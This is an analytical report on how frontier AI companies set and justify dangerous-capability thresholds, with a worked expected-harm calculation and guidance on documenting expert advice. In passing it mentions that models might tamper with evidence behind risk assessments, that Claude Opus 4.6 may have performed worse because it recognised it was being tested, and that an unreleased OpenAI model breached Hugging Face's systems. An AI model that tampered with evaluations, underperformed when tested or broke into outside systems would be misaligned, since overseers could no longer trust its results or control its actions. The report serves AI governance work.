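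Google DeepMind is clearer about its margin. It sets an "alert threshold", a type of evaluation cut-off, shortly before each critical level, early enough that a model should not go from below the alert to the critical level between two rounds of assessment. The size of the margin therefore depends on how fast models improve, and the company says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. It may also raise the alert if a model trips it but remains far from the critical level.

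### Google DeepMind's reasons for its security levels

Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security at each critical level for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The recommendations use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind added "Level 2+", which combines RAND's Level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It gives a short written reason for each recommendation, usually weighing the case for strong security against the case for going no further than the recommended level.

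| Threshold | Security | Why protect the weights | Why not go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak could do great damage | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber uplift | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm, and tighter security would slow innovation |
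| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | 2+ | No reason given | Harm would develop more slowly, and society has defences of its own |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The gains would come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities | None: the company accepts substantial costs to innovation |

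These entries are each about a hundred words or less and disclose nothing that would help an attacker, yet they are specific enough to criticise. The first assumes that whoever steals a model will be the one to use it. But a capable group could steal the weights and publish them, giving the model to amateurs who could never have broken in. Google DeepMind mentions leaks in the same entry but does not discuss what they mean for this assumption. The cyber entry relies on defenders adapting quickly after a theft, whereas OpenAI set its own cyber threshold out of concern that automated attacks would upset the balance between attackers and defenders. These positions may be compatible, but at least one company must be relying on unpublished evidence about how quickly defenders adapt.

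Most of the entries give harm to innovation as a reason for restraint but do not measure that harm. Google DeepMind also says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry applies them, and it reserves the right to lower a security level if public models with similar abilities have weaker protection.

These entries justify the safeguard for a model that has reached the threshold, but they don't explain why the threshold is where it is. The two entries on AI research come closest to doing so. They show why the company wants separate levels for acceleration and full automation, since a thief gains much more from a model at the higher level.

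### Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons and AI research

Anthropic comes closest to fully explaining a threshold in its row on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets this threshold when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic calls the primary barrier to developing such weapons. Footnotes specify that the weapons could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, that a team developing them might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the world-leading specialists it would have to recruit without the model might number in the hundreds.

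This explains the choice of level in a way that others can examine. Below that level, a shortage of specialists still holds the team back. A biologist could dispute this premise by arguing that materials, facilities or testing hold such a team back more than expertise does. Anthropic cites no evidence for the premise in the policy.

Anthropic's row on known weapons gives less explanation. It sets the threshold where a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic does not explain why it chose that group or how much help is significant.

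The thresholds in this policy also bind Anthropic less tightly than the word "threshold" might suggest. For each one, the company lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry column on its own because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That argument concerns the safeguards, not where the thresholds sit, which may be why the table of thresholds could stay in place despite the change.

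The most worked-over of the four is the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two cases:

- its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs;
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

For the acceleration case, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for a large part of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, so the effective scale of training grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a company that achieved an 81-fold increase in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. Anthropic points out that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice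 the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

Anthropic measures the doubling over at least three generations of models, against two baselines: the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that speed up the development of better ones. Anthropic gives no reason for requiring a doubling rather than a 50% increase, for the factor of five on cost, or for three generations.

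Anthropic used this purpose to settle one hard case, in which AI tools contribute more and more while other sources of progress dry up, so the overall rate stays flat. Progress would then be dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a flat trend is a reason to expect more of the same rather than a runaway acceleration. The argument is good if speed is the only worry. But Anthropic also writes that, at this threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to tamper with the evidence. That could happen even at a constant rate of progress. The separate threshold for misaligned systems may cover such a case, though Anthropic does not discuss the overlap.

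In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's amended share prospectus of 10 November, where it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the prospectus concerns the company's direction and the system card a single model. Under the definition, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

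Outside reviewers had already judged Anthropic's models to be closer to the company's early-warning threshold than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR had extensive non-public data, so the disagreement probably reflects the difficulty of applying the threshold as well as any lack of information.

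Under the policy, a model that crosses this line counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on that model, and its promises to delay development, which depend on what competitors are doing, can take effect. Readers would want to know why these duties begin at a doubling. Anthropic says it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, with lighter duties.

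### Astra and OpenAI's Critical line

OpenAI first used its Critical threshold for cyber in practice with GPT-6 Astra. Its first warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), was based on a few days of internal tests "in addition to expert assessments". On 18 August OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence", and on 1 September, after further tests, it named Astra its first Critical model.

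OpenAI explained the finding but not the threshold. In all three statements, it measures Astra against the April 2025 wording without defending that wording. The wording requires a model to break into many well-defended systems. A model that could break into only a few, such as those that run electricity grids, might already meet OpenAI's general description of Critical, which is an unprecedented route to severe harm.

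The missing argument for the threshold matters more now that a model has reached it. When OpenAI published the threshold, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it sounded "extremely high". Astra reached it less than 17 months later. A threshold can be far above the capabilities of existing models when it is set and still be badly placed in relation to harm. Where OpenAI set the threshold also determined when its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards took effect.

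As with High, OpenAI acted on Critical before it was sure that a model had reached it, so its working threshold was lower than the written one. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many governments, similarly found that thresholds are often implicit in companies' responses, so an outsider may have to infer a company's real limit from what the company does.

Working backwards in this way is unreliable, as events in August showed. Axios reported that OpenAI had changed several safety practices after the finding about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face's systems by another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research as a reason for urgency. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the change came from a model nearing Critical, or whether OpenAI would have taken the same steps without the breach.

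### Meta's method, and what xAI, Amazon and Microsoft published

Meta, in its framework of February 2025, started from the harm. It called its approach outcomes-led, and the reasoning runs backwards through four steps:

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome that it wants to prevent, such as the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a large company's well-protected network.
2. It describes threat scenarios, each of which sets out how someone could bring that outcome about.
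3. It works out which abilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed.
4. It tests whether a model has those abilities, and asks whether the model would make the scenario possible.

The last step determines the threshold. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario, meaning the scenario could not happen without it, Meta classes the risk as critical and says it would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not make the scenario possible, Meta classes the risk as high and says it would not release the model.

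The advantage of this order is that every threshold is tied to a harm from the start. The threshold is there because a particular disaster becomes achievable at that point. When a company starts from an ability, as OpenAI did with its cyber threshold, it has to explain the connection to harm separately, and it may not do so.

Meta's method covers only the outcomes that Meta thought of, so a model could be dangerous in a way that matches no scenario. The level also depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario. Once a rival's model enables the same scenario, a second model may no longer do so uniquely, and the level could then rise or fall with the rest of the market. The derivation doesn't specify how detailed a scenario should be, either. A scenario that assumes a skilled and well-funded attacker gives a lower threshold than one that assumes an amateur, because the skilled attacker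 needs less from the model.

xAI's framework of August 2025 put numbers on some of its limits. For questions about restricted biological and chemical topics, the company aimed to have its model answer fewer than one in twenty. A limit of this kind is admirably easy to check, but it is an evaluation cut-off for the safeguards and not a level of dangerous ability. It also needs a reason of its own. One dangerous answer in twenty might be harmless if each answer is a fragment that a user could find in a library, or far too many if a patient user can ask twenty times.

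In its February 2025 framework, Amazon defined its cyber threshold as giving a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities. This specifies who gets the uplift and what it is compared with, which OpenAI's cyber threshold does not. The definition does not explain why the concern is a moderately skilled attacker rather than a beginner. Microsoft also defined its levels in words, for flexibility.

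### Named bodies and unnamed experts

The frameworks often mention consultation but name few of those consulted. Google DeepMind says it analyses the risk of a model near a threshold by "involving internal and external experts as needed", will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and "may engage relevant external actors, including governments". These phrases identify nobody and would be accurate even if Google DeepMind had consulted no one. They mostly concern how the company assesses a model or runs its overall approach, and none is about who helped to set a level.

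In a footnote, Google DeepMind links to publications by the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum as part of the "broader conversation" that informed its framework. These links do not show that the organisations advised Google DeepMind or approved its thresholds. The UK government, for example, may have had no opinion on whether "severe scale" is the right test for cyberattacks. Similarly, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's security scale, but that does not mean RAND endorsed their thresholds. An unsigned newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower thresholds but judged that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

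Anthropic says that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and that its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers. It mentions no outside expert or government in connection with the four thresholds. Outsiders evidently had some influence, however. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy updates page that "readers noted two areas" where the language could be clearer, including the definition of the AI research threshold. In July it attributed further revisions to issues that had "come up in discussion". Anthropic does not say who these people were, or whether any of them wanted a different level and not just clearer wording.

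Anthropic requires the people who check its risk reports to have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. It has no similar rules for the people who advise on a threshold, although bad advice at that stage would affect every later report.

OpenAI's "expert assessments" of Astra are a similar case. The phrase leaves open whether the experts were employees, contractors or government specialists, but they were assessing the model. Meta said in 2025 that it ran its threat exercises internally and, where it needed their knowledge, with outside specialists, whom it described by field.

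Companies may have good reasons for some of this silence. An adviser on biological weapons might not want to be publicly identified as one, and a government agency might give advice on condition that the company not mention it. A company could still disclose the number and kind of advisers it consulted on a given threshold (for example, two national laboratories and four academic virologists) and whether they agreed with it, but none of the phrases above does this.

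### What the companies admit they do not know

The companies are more open about uncertainty than about advice, but most of the uncertainty they admit is about whether a particular model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that the decision would not rest on those assessments alone. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

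Doubts about where a threshold should be set are rarer and more useful. Anthropic admits that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and works through the case that caused the difficulty. Google DeepMind says in its note on manipulation that further research may substantially change the threshold. In its verdicts on Astra, OpenAI expresses doubt about the model but treats the Critical threshold as fixed.

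Most of the explanations for saying little come from Anthropic. It writes that at this stage of AI's development it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be necessary. It abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them "overly rigid", and in 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. Anthropic gives legal obligations, commercial secrets, public safety and privacy as grounds for redacting the reports on its models. It promises to disclose each redaction, but warns that its justification will often be "very high-level". When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

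These are reasonable grounds for not fixing tests and safeguards years ahead, but weaker grounds for not explaining a threshold, because the company has already publicly committed to it. Even when the science is immature, a company can give a provisional reason and say how confident it is in that reason, as Google DeepMind did for manipulation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has about two pages on the revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and more than sixty in its chapter on misaligned models, according to its contents list. Some of that difference is to be expected, since a complex safety argument takes longer to set out than a definition.

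Some of the missing reasons may be in documents the public does not see. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the "publicly available summary" of the Safety and Security Framework it keeps for the European Code of Practice. If OpenAI has complied with the Code, the full version justifies its risk tiers. Anthropic likewise addresses California's definitions and other legal requirements in compliance documents separate from the policy in which it sets its thresholds.

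## Writing the reasoning from harm to threshold, with a worked example

A developer that wants the public, and not only a regulator, to see why a capability threshold sits where it does can set out its reasoning in seven steps:

1. Name the harm, the people who would cause it, and the unit for counting it, such as deaths or dollars a year.
2. State the risk tolerance in that unit.
3. Build a risk model that runs from the start of an attack to the harm.
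4. Use the risk model to find the ability at which an AI model would push the harm past the tolerance.
5. Set the threshold at or below that ability, with a margin for error.
6. List every input to the estimate, with its source.
7. Record who disagreed, about what, and why the developer decided as it did.

### Fixing the tolerance before the estimate

A developer sets its risk tolerance early, as the EU Code also requires, so that it can't adjust the tolerance to suit its risk estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a developer first state the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, then use this to help set its capability thresholds. It can then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides whether to train or release a model. The developer does the difficult work of estimating risk when it sets a threshold,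 and after that it only has to test for abilities.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. The researchers point out that this can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may never get hold of the model or society may strengthen its defences. It can also make a threshold too lax, because a modest ability used by thousands of petty criminals may do more damage than a spectacular one that few people can use.

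A tolerance is hard to interpret unless the developer says which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators once set three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits. By the same logic, a tolerance for attacks on hospitals alone has to be stricter than a tolerance for all cyberattacks. A period of twelve months suits a company's planning, but it would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

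The developer should also state the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also has to say whether the baseline includes competitors' models. If every company includes the models it expects from its rivals, each can justify acting recklessly by assuming the others will.

Other industries offer only limited help in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues give one in a million a year as a common limit on an individual's risk of death, citing the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) as one example. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For 1,000 deaths, the limits in one survey range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A developer that borrows a figure therefore has to explain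 why it chose that industry.

The company also has to explain how it weighed the benefits of its models. Koessler and colleagues cite the same British document for the rule that benefits do not excuse a risk above the unacceptable level. They think this rule applies when someone uses a limit, and that whoever defines the limit should always consider benefits. They would prefer regulators to define it, since the harm falls on people outside the company, but want companies to do so if regulators don't.

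### The expected-harm method

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues turned this advice into arithmetic for cyberattacks. They take each route by which an attacker could cause harm and multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, subtract the first result from the second, and add up the differences across all the routes.

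The probability of success usually depends on other probabilities. If an attacker has to get through several stages in turn, the overall chance is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If an attacker tries two routes and needs only one to work, the chance of getting in is one minus the chance that both fail. If the routes have independent chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

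One line of their calculation covers ransomware and similar attacks on large organisations. They start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%, or 5,000. They assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success causes $4 million in harm, which comes to $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs. Ten such lines add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

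The method also sets a target for safeguards. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure figure, which is 1 for public access, 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download, and a small fraction for access restricted to vetted customers. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9). An auditor can then test whether identity checks and monitoring reduce the harm by that much, which they could not do if the developer promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

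Most of these inputs are the paper's own assumptions, as it acknowledges. The ten baseline figures were constructed to sum to the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime, so they are not independent evidence for that total. For one route, the paper estimates the chance of success at 60% from the test and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the stages, and it reports the sevenfold gap as an open question. A developer that publishes its estimates should also report such gaps, because a reader who sees only the 60% has no reason to doubt it.

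The dollar figures show why hacking ability matters, but the proposed cyber threshold doesn't follow from them. A model would reach the lowest level of their scheme once it could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They defend this line by noting that no model before 2026 had done it, and by arguing that a line between no success and any success is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. They say the line would stand even if the harm estimates changed. But by their own figures, a model that never completes the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through common crime such as phishing and email fraud. A model would therefore exceed a $1 billion tolerance long before it reached the threshold.

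The $1 billion figure is also hard to compare with the estimate, because California's law applies it to a single incident, while the estimate is an annual total made up largely of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues note this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. A developer setting a binding tolerance would have to remove the mismatch.

### A worked example with invented figures

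Every number in this example is invented. A developer worries that criminal gangs will use its model to break into small businesses. It decides to accept at most $20 million a year in added harm from such break-ins.

Without AI, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. The developer estimates that with a model that can carry out a whole break-in without help, the gangs would make 1,500 attempts and 3% would succeed, for an expected harm of $45 million. The model would add $25 million, which is above the tolerance.

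Suppose a colleague thinks 2.5% is a better estimate of success with AI. The expected harm falls to $37.5 million and the added harm to $17.5 million, which is below the tolerance, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the conclusion. No plausible experiment could settle which estimate is right. Even if the developer could stage realistic break-ins, it would need about 18,000 independent trials to measure a 3% rate to within a quarter of a percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

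A reader who sees only the conclusion, or only the $25 million, can't tell how fragile it is. The reader needs each input, its source, and the value at which the verdict changes while the other inputs stay the same:

| Input (invented) | Value used | Verdict flips at | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | $20 million a year of added harm | $25 million | Who set it, on what date, and why |
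| Attempts without AI | 1,000 a year | 1,250 | The records or surveys behind the count, and the year they cover |
| Success without AI | 2% | 2.5% | Which tools the attackers are assumed to have |
| Attempts with AI | 1,500 a year | 1,333 | Why gangs would try more often, and who would be new to the crime |
| Success with AI | 3% | 2.67% | The test results and expert judgments behind it |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $800,000 | What the figure includes, such as ransom, lost business or repairs |

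The second and third rows show that a developer can reach a different verdict without changing its assessment of the model. If it counts rivals' AI tools as part of the baseline, so that 2.5% of attempts succeed without its own model, the added harm falls to $20 million and no longer exceeds the tolerance.

Some inputs are definitions, and these are easy to leave out. The example applies the 3% to all 1,500 attempts. If instead the 1,000 attempts that would have happened anyway still succeed 2% of the time, and only the 500 extra ones succeed 3% of the time, the added harm is 500 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $15 million, and the model passes. Anterola and colleagues use this narrower definition in their totals. Either choice can be defended, but a reader who doesn't know which one the developer made can't check the calculation.

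The inputs may also depend on each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that more people would probably attempt a crime if it succeeded more often, and that its calculations don't capture this. In the example, someone who lowers the success rate to 2.5% should perhaps lower the number of attempts as well. With 1,400 attempts, the added harm would be only $15 million.

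### From one estimate to a threshold

The calculation so far judges one ability. To place a threshold, the developer has to repeat it for weaker abilities and find where the tolerance breaks. The invented figures continue here, with low, middle and high estimates of success in place of a single one:

| What the model can do | Attempts a year | Success: low, middle, high | Added harm: low, middle, high |
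|---|---|---|---|
| Write convincing messages to victims | 1,200 | 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.5% | $4.0m, $6.4m, $10.0m |
| Break in with a person directing each step | 1,400 | 2.2%, 2.6%, 3.0% | $10.8m, $16.4m, $22.0m |
| Carry out the whole break-in alone | 1,500 | 2.5%, 3.0%, 3.5% | $17.5m, $25.0m, $32.5m |

If the developer uses the middle estimates, they first exceed the tolerance when the model works alone, so the threshold belongs there. If it uses the high estimates, they already exceed the tolerance when a person directs each step, so the threshold moves down a level. The difference between these two rules is the margin. The second row also gives an estimate for the case OpenAI's critic raised, a model that helps human hackers without automating the attack.

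The size of the margin depends on values as well as evidence. Koessler and colleagues advise a larger margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limits reflect similar caution, requiring an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A developer could reasonably use its middle estimates for stolen money and its high estimates for deaths, provided it says so.

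The table also gives a target for safeguards. At the highest ability, the middle estimate is $25 million and the tolerance is $20 million, so safeguards have to cut exposure to 80% of what it would otherwise be. At the high estimate of $32.5 million, they have to cut it to about 62%. The developer then has to show that its account checks and monitoring achieve one of these reductions.

### Why biology has no number yet

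Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before reaching a number. The first obstacle is the baseline. People can correct a bad cybercrime estimate using reports, insurance claims and lists of known software flaws, but successful sophisticated biological attacks are almost absent from the modern record. Nobody has observed their frequency, success rate or harm, so experts can only judge what a hypothetical attacker would achieve. Consulting more experts would narrow the spread of these judgments but wouldn't test them against events.

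The tests of AI models are also weaker for biology than for cyber. The simulated network attack used for cyber runs from beginning to end, models had not yet mastered it at the time of the study, and an outside body had used it repeatedly. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test with all three properties. Questions about planning had become too easy to distinguish between models. The closest thing to a full test was a set of trials in which Anthropic compared people with and without a model's help. Their scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The groups were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the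 dip could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have recognised that it was being tested and performed worse for that reason.

The structure of the risk model is uncertain too. Some steps towards a weapon need information, which AI models readily supply, while others need materials and hands-on skill. If every step is necessary, even a lot of help with the information steps barely changes the overall chance of success. If an attacker can get round a difficult step in several ways, multiplying the probabilities of the steps understates the danger. Experts disagree about which is true, and the answer may differ between amateurs and professionals.

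They instead describe the threshold they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate the uplift at each step, with ranges, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a ratio fixed in advance and the uplift came at the steps that hold attackers back today. Researchers can use this description to see which studies to run. A developer that needs a biological threshold now will have to justify it in words.

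### What a sound qualitative rationale contains

A rationale in words can keep all seven steps and replace the multiplication with an argument about what holds attackers back. The writer describes the attackers and what they can already do without the model, names the barrier that stops them, gives evidence that this barrier matters more than others, and explains why a model at the threshold would remove it. The writer then explains what a weaker model would leave in place. Anthropic's row on novel weapons includes the central part of such an argument, the shortage of specialists, but not the evidence.

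According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), AI companies' biosafety thresholds are mostly variations on the same one, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources. The brief acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each developer decides for itself. A qualitative rationale therefore has to describe what a significant difference would look like.

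Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the point where people with an undergraduate science degree, using the model, can complete a harmless stand-in laboratory task as reliably as trained technicians. The developer explains that five of its seven advisers think a lack of practical skill mainly stops such people from making a weapon today, while two think materials are the bigger obstacle. It acknowledges that the task covers only part of the work of making a weapon, and it promises to lower the threshold if a trial shows that people can make up for missing skill by following the model's instructions step by step. This invented rationale gives no probability of an attack, but a biologist could still dispute each part of it. Some real rationales would need further detail that must be left out of the public version.

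The baseline needs its own sentence. The Frontier Model Forum observes that fixing the baseline to one year keeps a dangerous ability from looking harmless just because other tools have also improved. But a fixed baseline may become unrealistic over time. A developer can choose a fixed or an updated baseline, but should explain why, because the choice will affect every later assessment.

A developer can also use semi-quantitative estimates, which fall between words and exact figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) mentions them, and Murray and colleagues describe a scheme that places likelihood and severity in bands that each cover a wide range of values. Bands suit a developer whose experts agree that one scenario is at least ten times more likely than another but can't put a figure on either.

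### The objection of false precision

A figure can look more certain than it is, and frontier AI has no accident record to check it against. The Frontier Model Forum gave two further reasons for caution in February 2025: frontier AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and its effects depend on complicated interactions between technology and society. The invented example supports the objection, since half a percentage point was enough to reverse the verdict. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a developer could exploit the uncertainty to reach the estimate it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

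Describing the risk in words doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer that writes that its model does not "significantly" increase the risk has still made a judgment about attempts, success and harm, but readers can't see which part of it to question. Murray and colleagues add that such a statement is very hard to prove wrong. By contrast, if a developer predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten and the yearly figures then show no change, someone has to re-examine the inputs.

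This reply works best where yearly figures exist. They exist for cybercrime, although they arrive slowly and many other things affect them. In biology, a prediction could be badly wrong for decades without any event to expose it, so a precise figure would create false confidence without the benefit of correction. That is a good reason to accept numbers for cybercrime and refuse them for biology, but a developer that refuses them everywhere needs a different reason.

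Ranges help in either case, but they can also mislead. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect describe how unsure the experts are about an average. They don't cover rare, enormous events, and the method probably underestimates the total risk where such events matter. If testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, every estimate based on the tests will be too low, and the range won't show it. A published range should therefore come with a sentence on what it leaves out.

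How a developer presents a figure makes some difference. Anterola and colleagues give their headline result to four significant figures, as $67.90 billion, although it scales with a baseline that could plausibly be five times smaller or twice as large. The result could therefore be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Their conclusion that public access would exceed $1 billion holds across that range, so leading with the range would not have weakened it.

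A developer can also make it harder to steer an estimate towards a convenient answer. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess different steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the total estimate, and bringing in a larger and more varied group of outside assessors.

More broadly, they advise that estimates should inform a threshold but not determine it. A company might estimate that a threshold allows more risk than it meant to accept, yet keep it because the capability brings substantial benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is reasonable while estimates are so weak, but it could also let a company ignore any result it disliked. If the company published the estimate, its decision and the reason for the difference between them, outsiders could see whether the decision was justified.

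### What a consultation record contains

Many of the inputs above come from expert judgment, so a reader needs to know whose judgment it was. Companies disclose little about this in their frameworks. A consultation record should state who the experts were, what the developer asked them, how they gave their answers, how much the answers differed, what interests the experts had, and what the developer did with the advice.

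The developer doesn't have to name the experts if they have a reason to stay anonymous, but it should say what qualified them. The Frontier Model Forum bases its account of a consensus on discussions with "academia, industry, and government participants", a description that leaves unclear how many people took part and whether any were virologists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, is more informative. To qualify, a participant needed at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantive research contributions in the field. The organisers also looked for people from different regions, sectors and kinds of expertise. A developer could publish criteria like these without identifying anyone.

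Most advisers will say yes if asked whether a threshold seems reasonable, so the question needs to be specific. Murray and colleagues ask how likely it is that a crime group with full access to an AI model could build a certain kind of malware, if a given task is the hardest the model can solve. They define the hardest task as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing at anything more difficult. For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.

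The procedure affects the answers too. The Delphi method, a long-established way of questioning experts, is based on repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026). Murray and colleagues use a variant in which the experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates, then revise them. The private first round records what each expert thought before a confident colleague spoke. The discussion lets the others challenge an expert who has given too much weight to a recent and much-discussed failure, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns may happen.

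The record should also state whether the experts were people, because a reader who sees "a panel of five" will assume five humans. Few people know both AI and a particular danger well, and simulated experts may be a sensible way to fill the gaps. Murray and colleagues tested this by having language models play the part of security specialists. The simulated estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts, and in one comparison were substantially more pessimistic about how useful certain AI models would be to attackers.

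An average can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose that eight experts in the invented example estimated the success rate for a model that works alone as 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.6%, 2.6%, 3.3%, 3.5%, 3.5% and 3.5%. The average is 3%, which is above the 2.67% at which the verdict changes. Yet four of the eight estimates are below 2.67%, so the panel was evenly split on whether the model breaks the tolerance. A developer that published only the average would hide that split. It should also publish the reasons on each side, since the two groups may be imagining different attackers.

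A statement of interests can be short. The one in Koessler and colleagues' paper discloses that an author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company and that the authors have no other relevant interests. For a developer's advisers, the statement should cover payment, shares, recent employment and contracts with the developer or its competitors. An expert with such an interest may still be the best person to ask.

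The developer then has to say what it did with the advice, including the parts it rejected. Otherwise, a list of advisers looks like a list of supporters. Murray and colleagues name their advisers and reviewers and state that giving advice does not imply endorsement of the paper. A developer could print a similar statement beside its threshold.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modeled a single scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, with ten inputs and five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, in at least two rounds, and the work took weeks or months. A developer with less time could first calculate the value at which each input would flip the verdict, as in the table above, and consult experts only on the inputs whose estimates are close to that value.

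For the invented example, the whole record would fit on half a page:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Experts | Eight people: four who investigate break-ins, two insurance analysts and two academics, each with at least five years' experience; three asked to remain anonymous |
| Question | "If a model could carry out a whole break-in at a small business without help, what share of gangs' attempts with it would succeed?" |
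| Procedure | Written estimates made alone, one discussion, then revised estimates; no simulated experts |
| Answers | 2.5% to 3.5%, with an average of 3%; four below the 2.67% at which the verdict flips and four above |
| Disagreement | The lower group expected small businesses to adopt automated defences within a year; the higher group did not |
| Interests | Two experts had done paid work for the developer in the past year; both estimated 2.5%, and without them the average is 3.2% |
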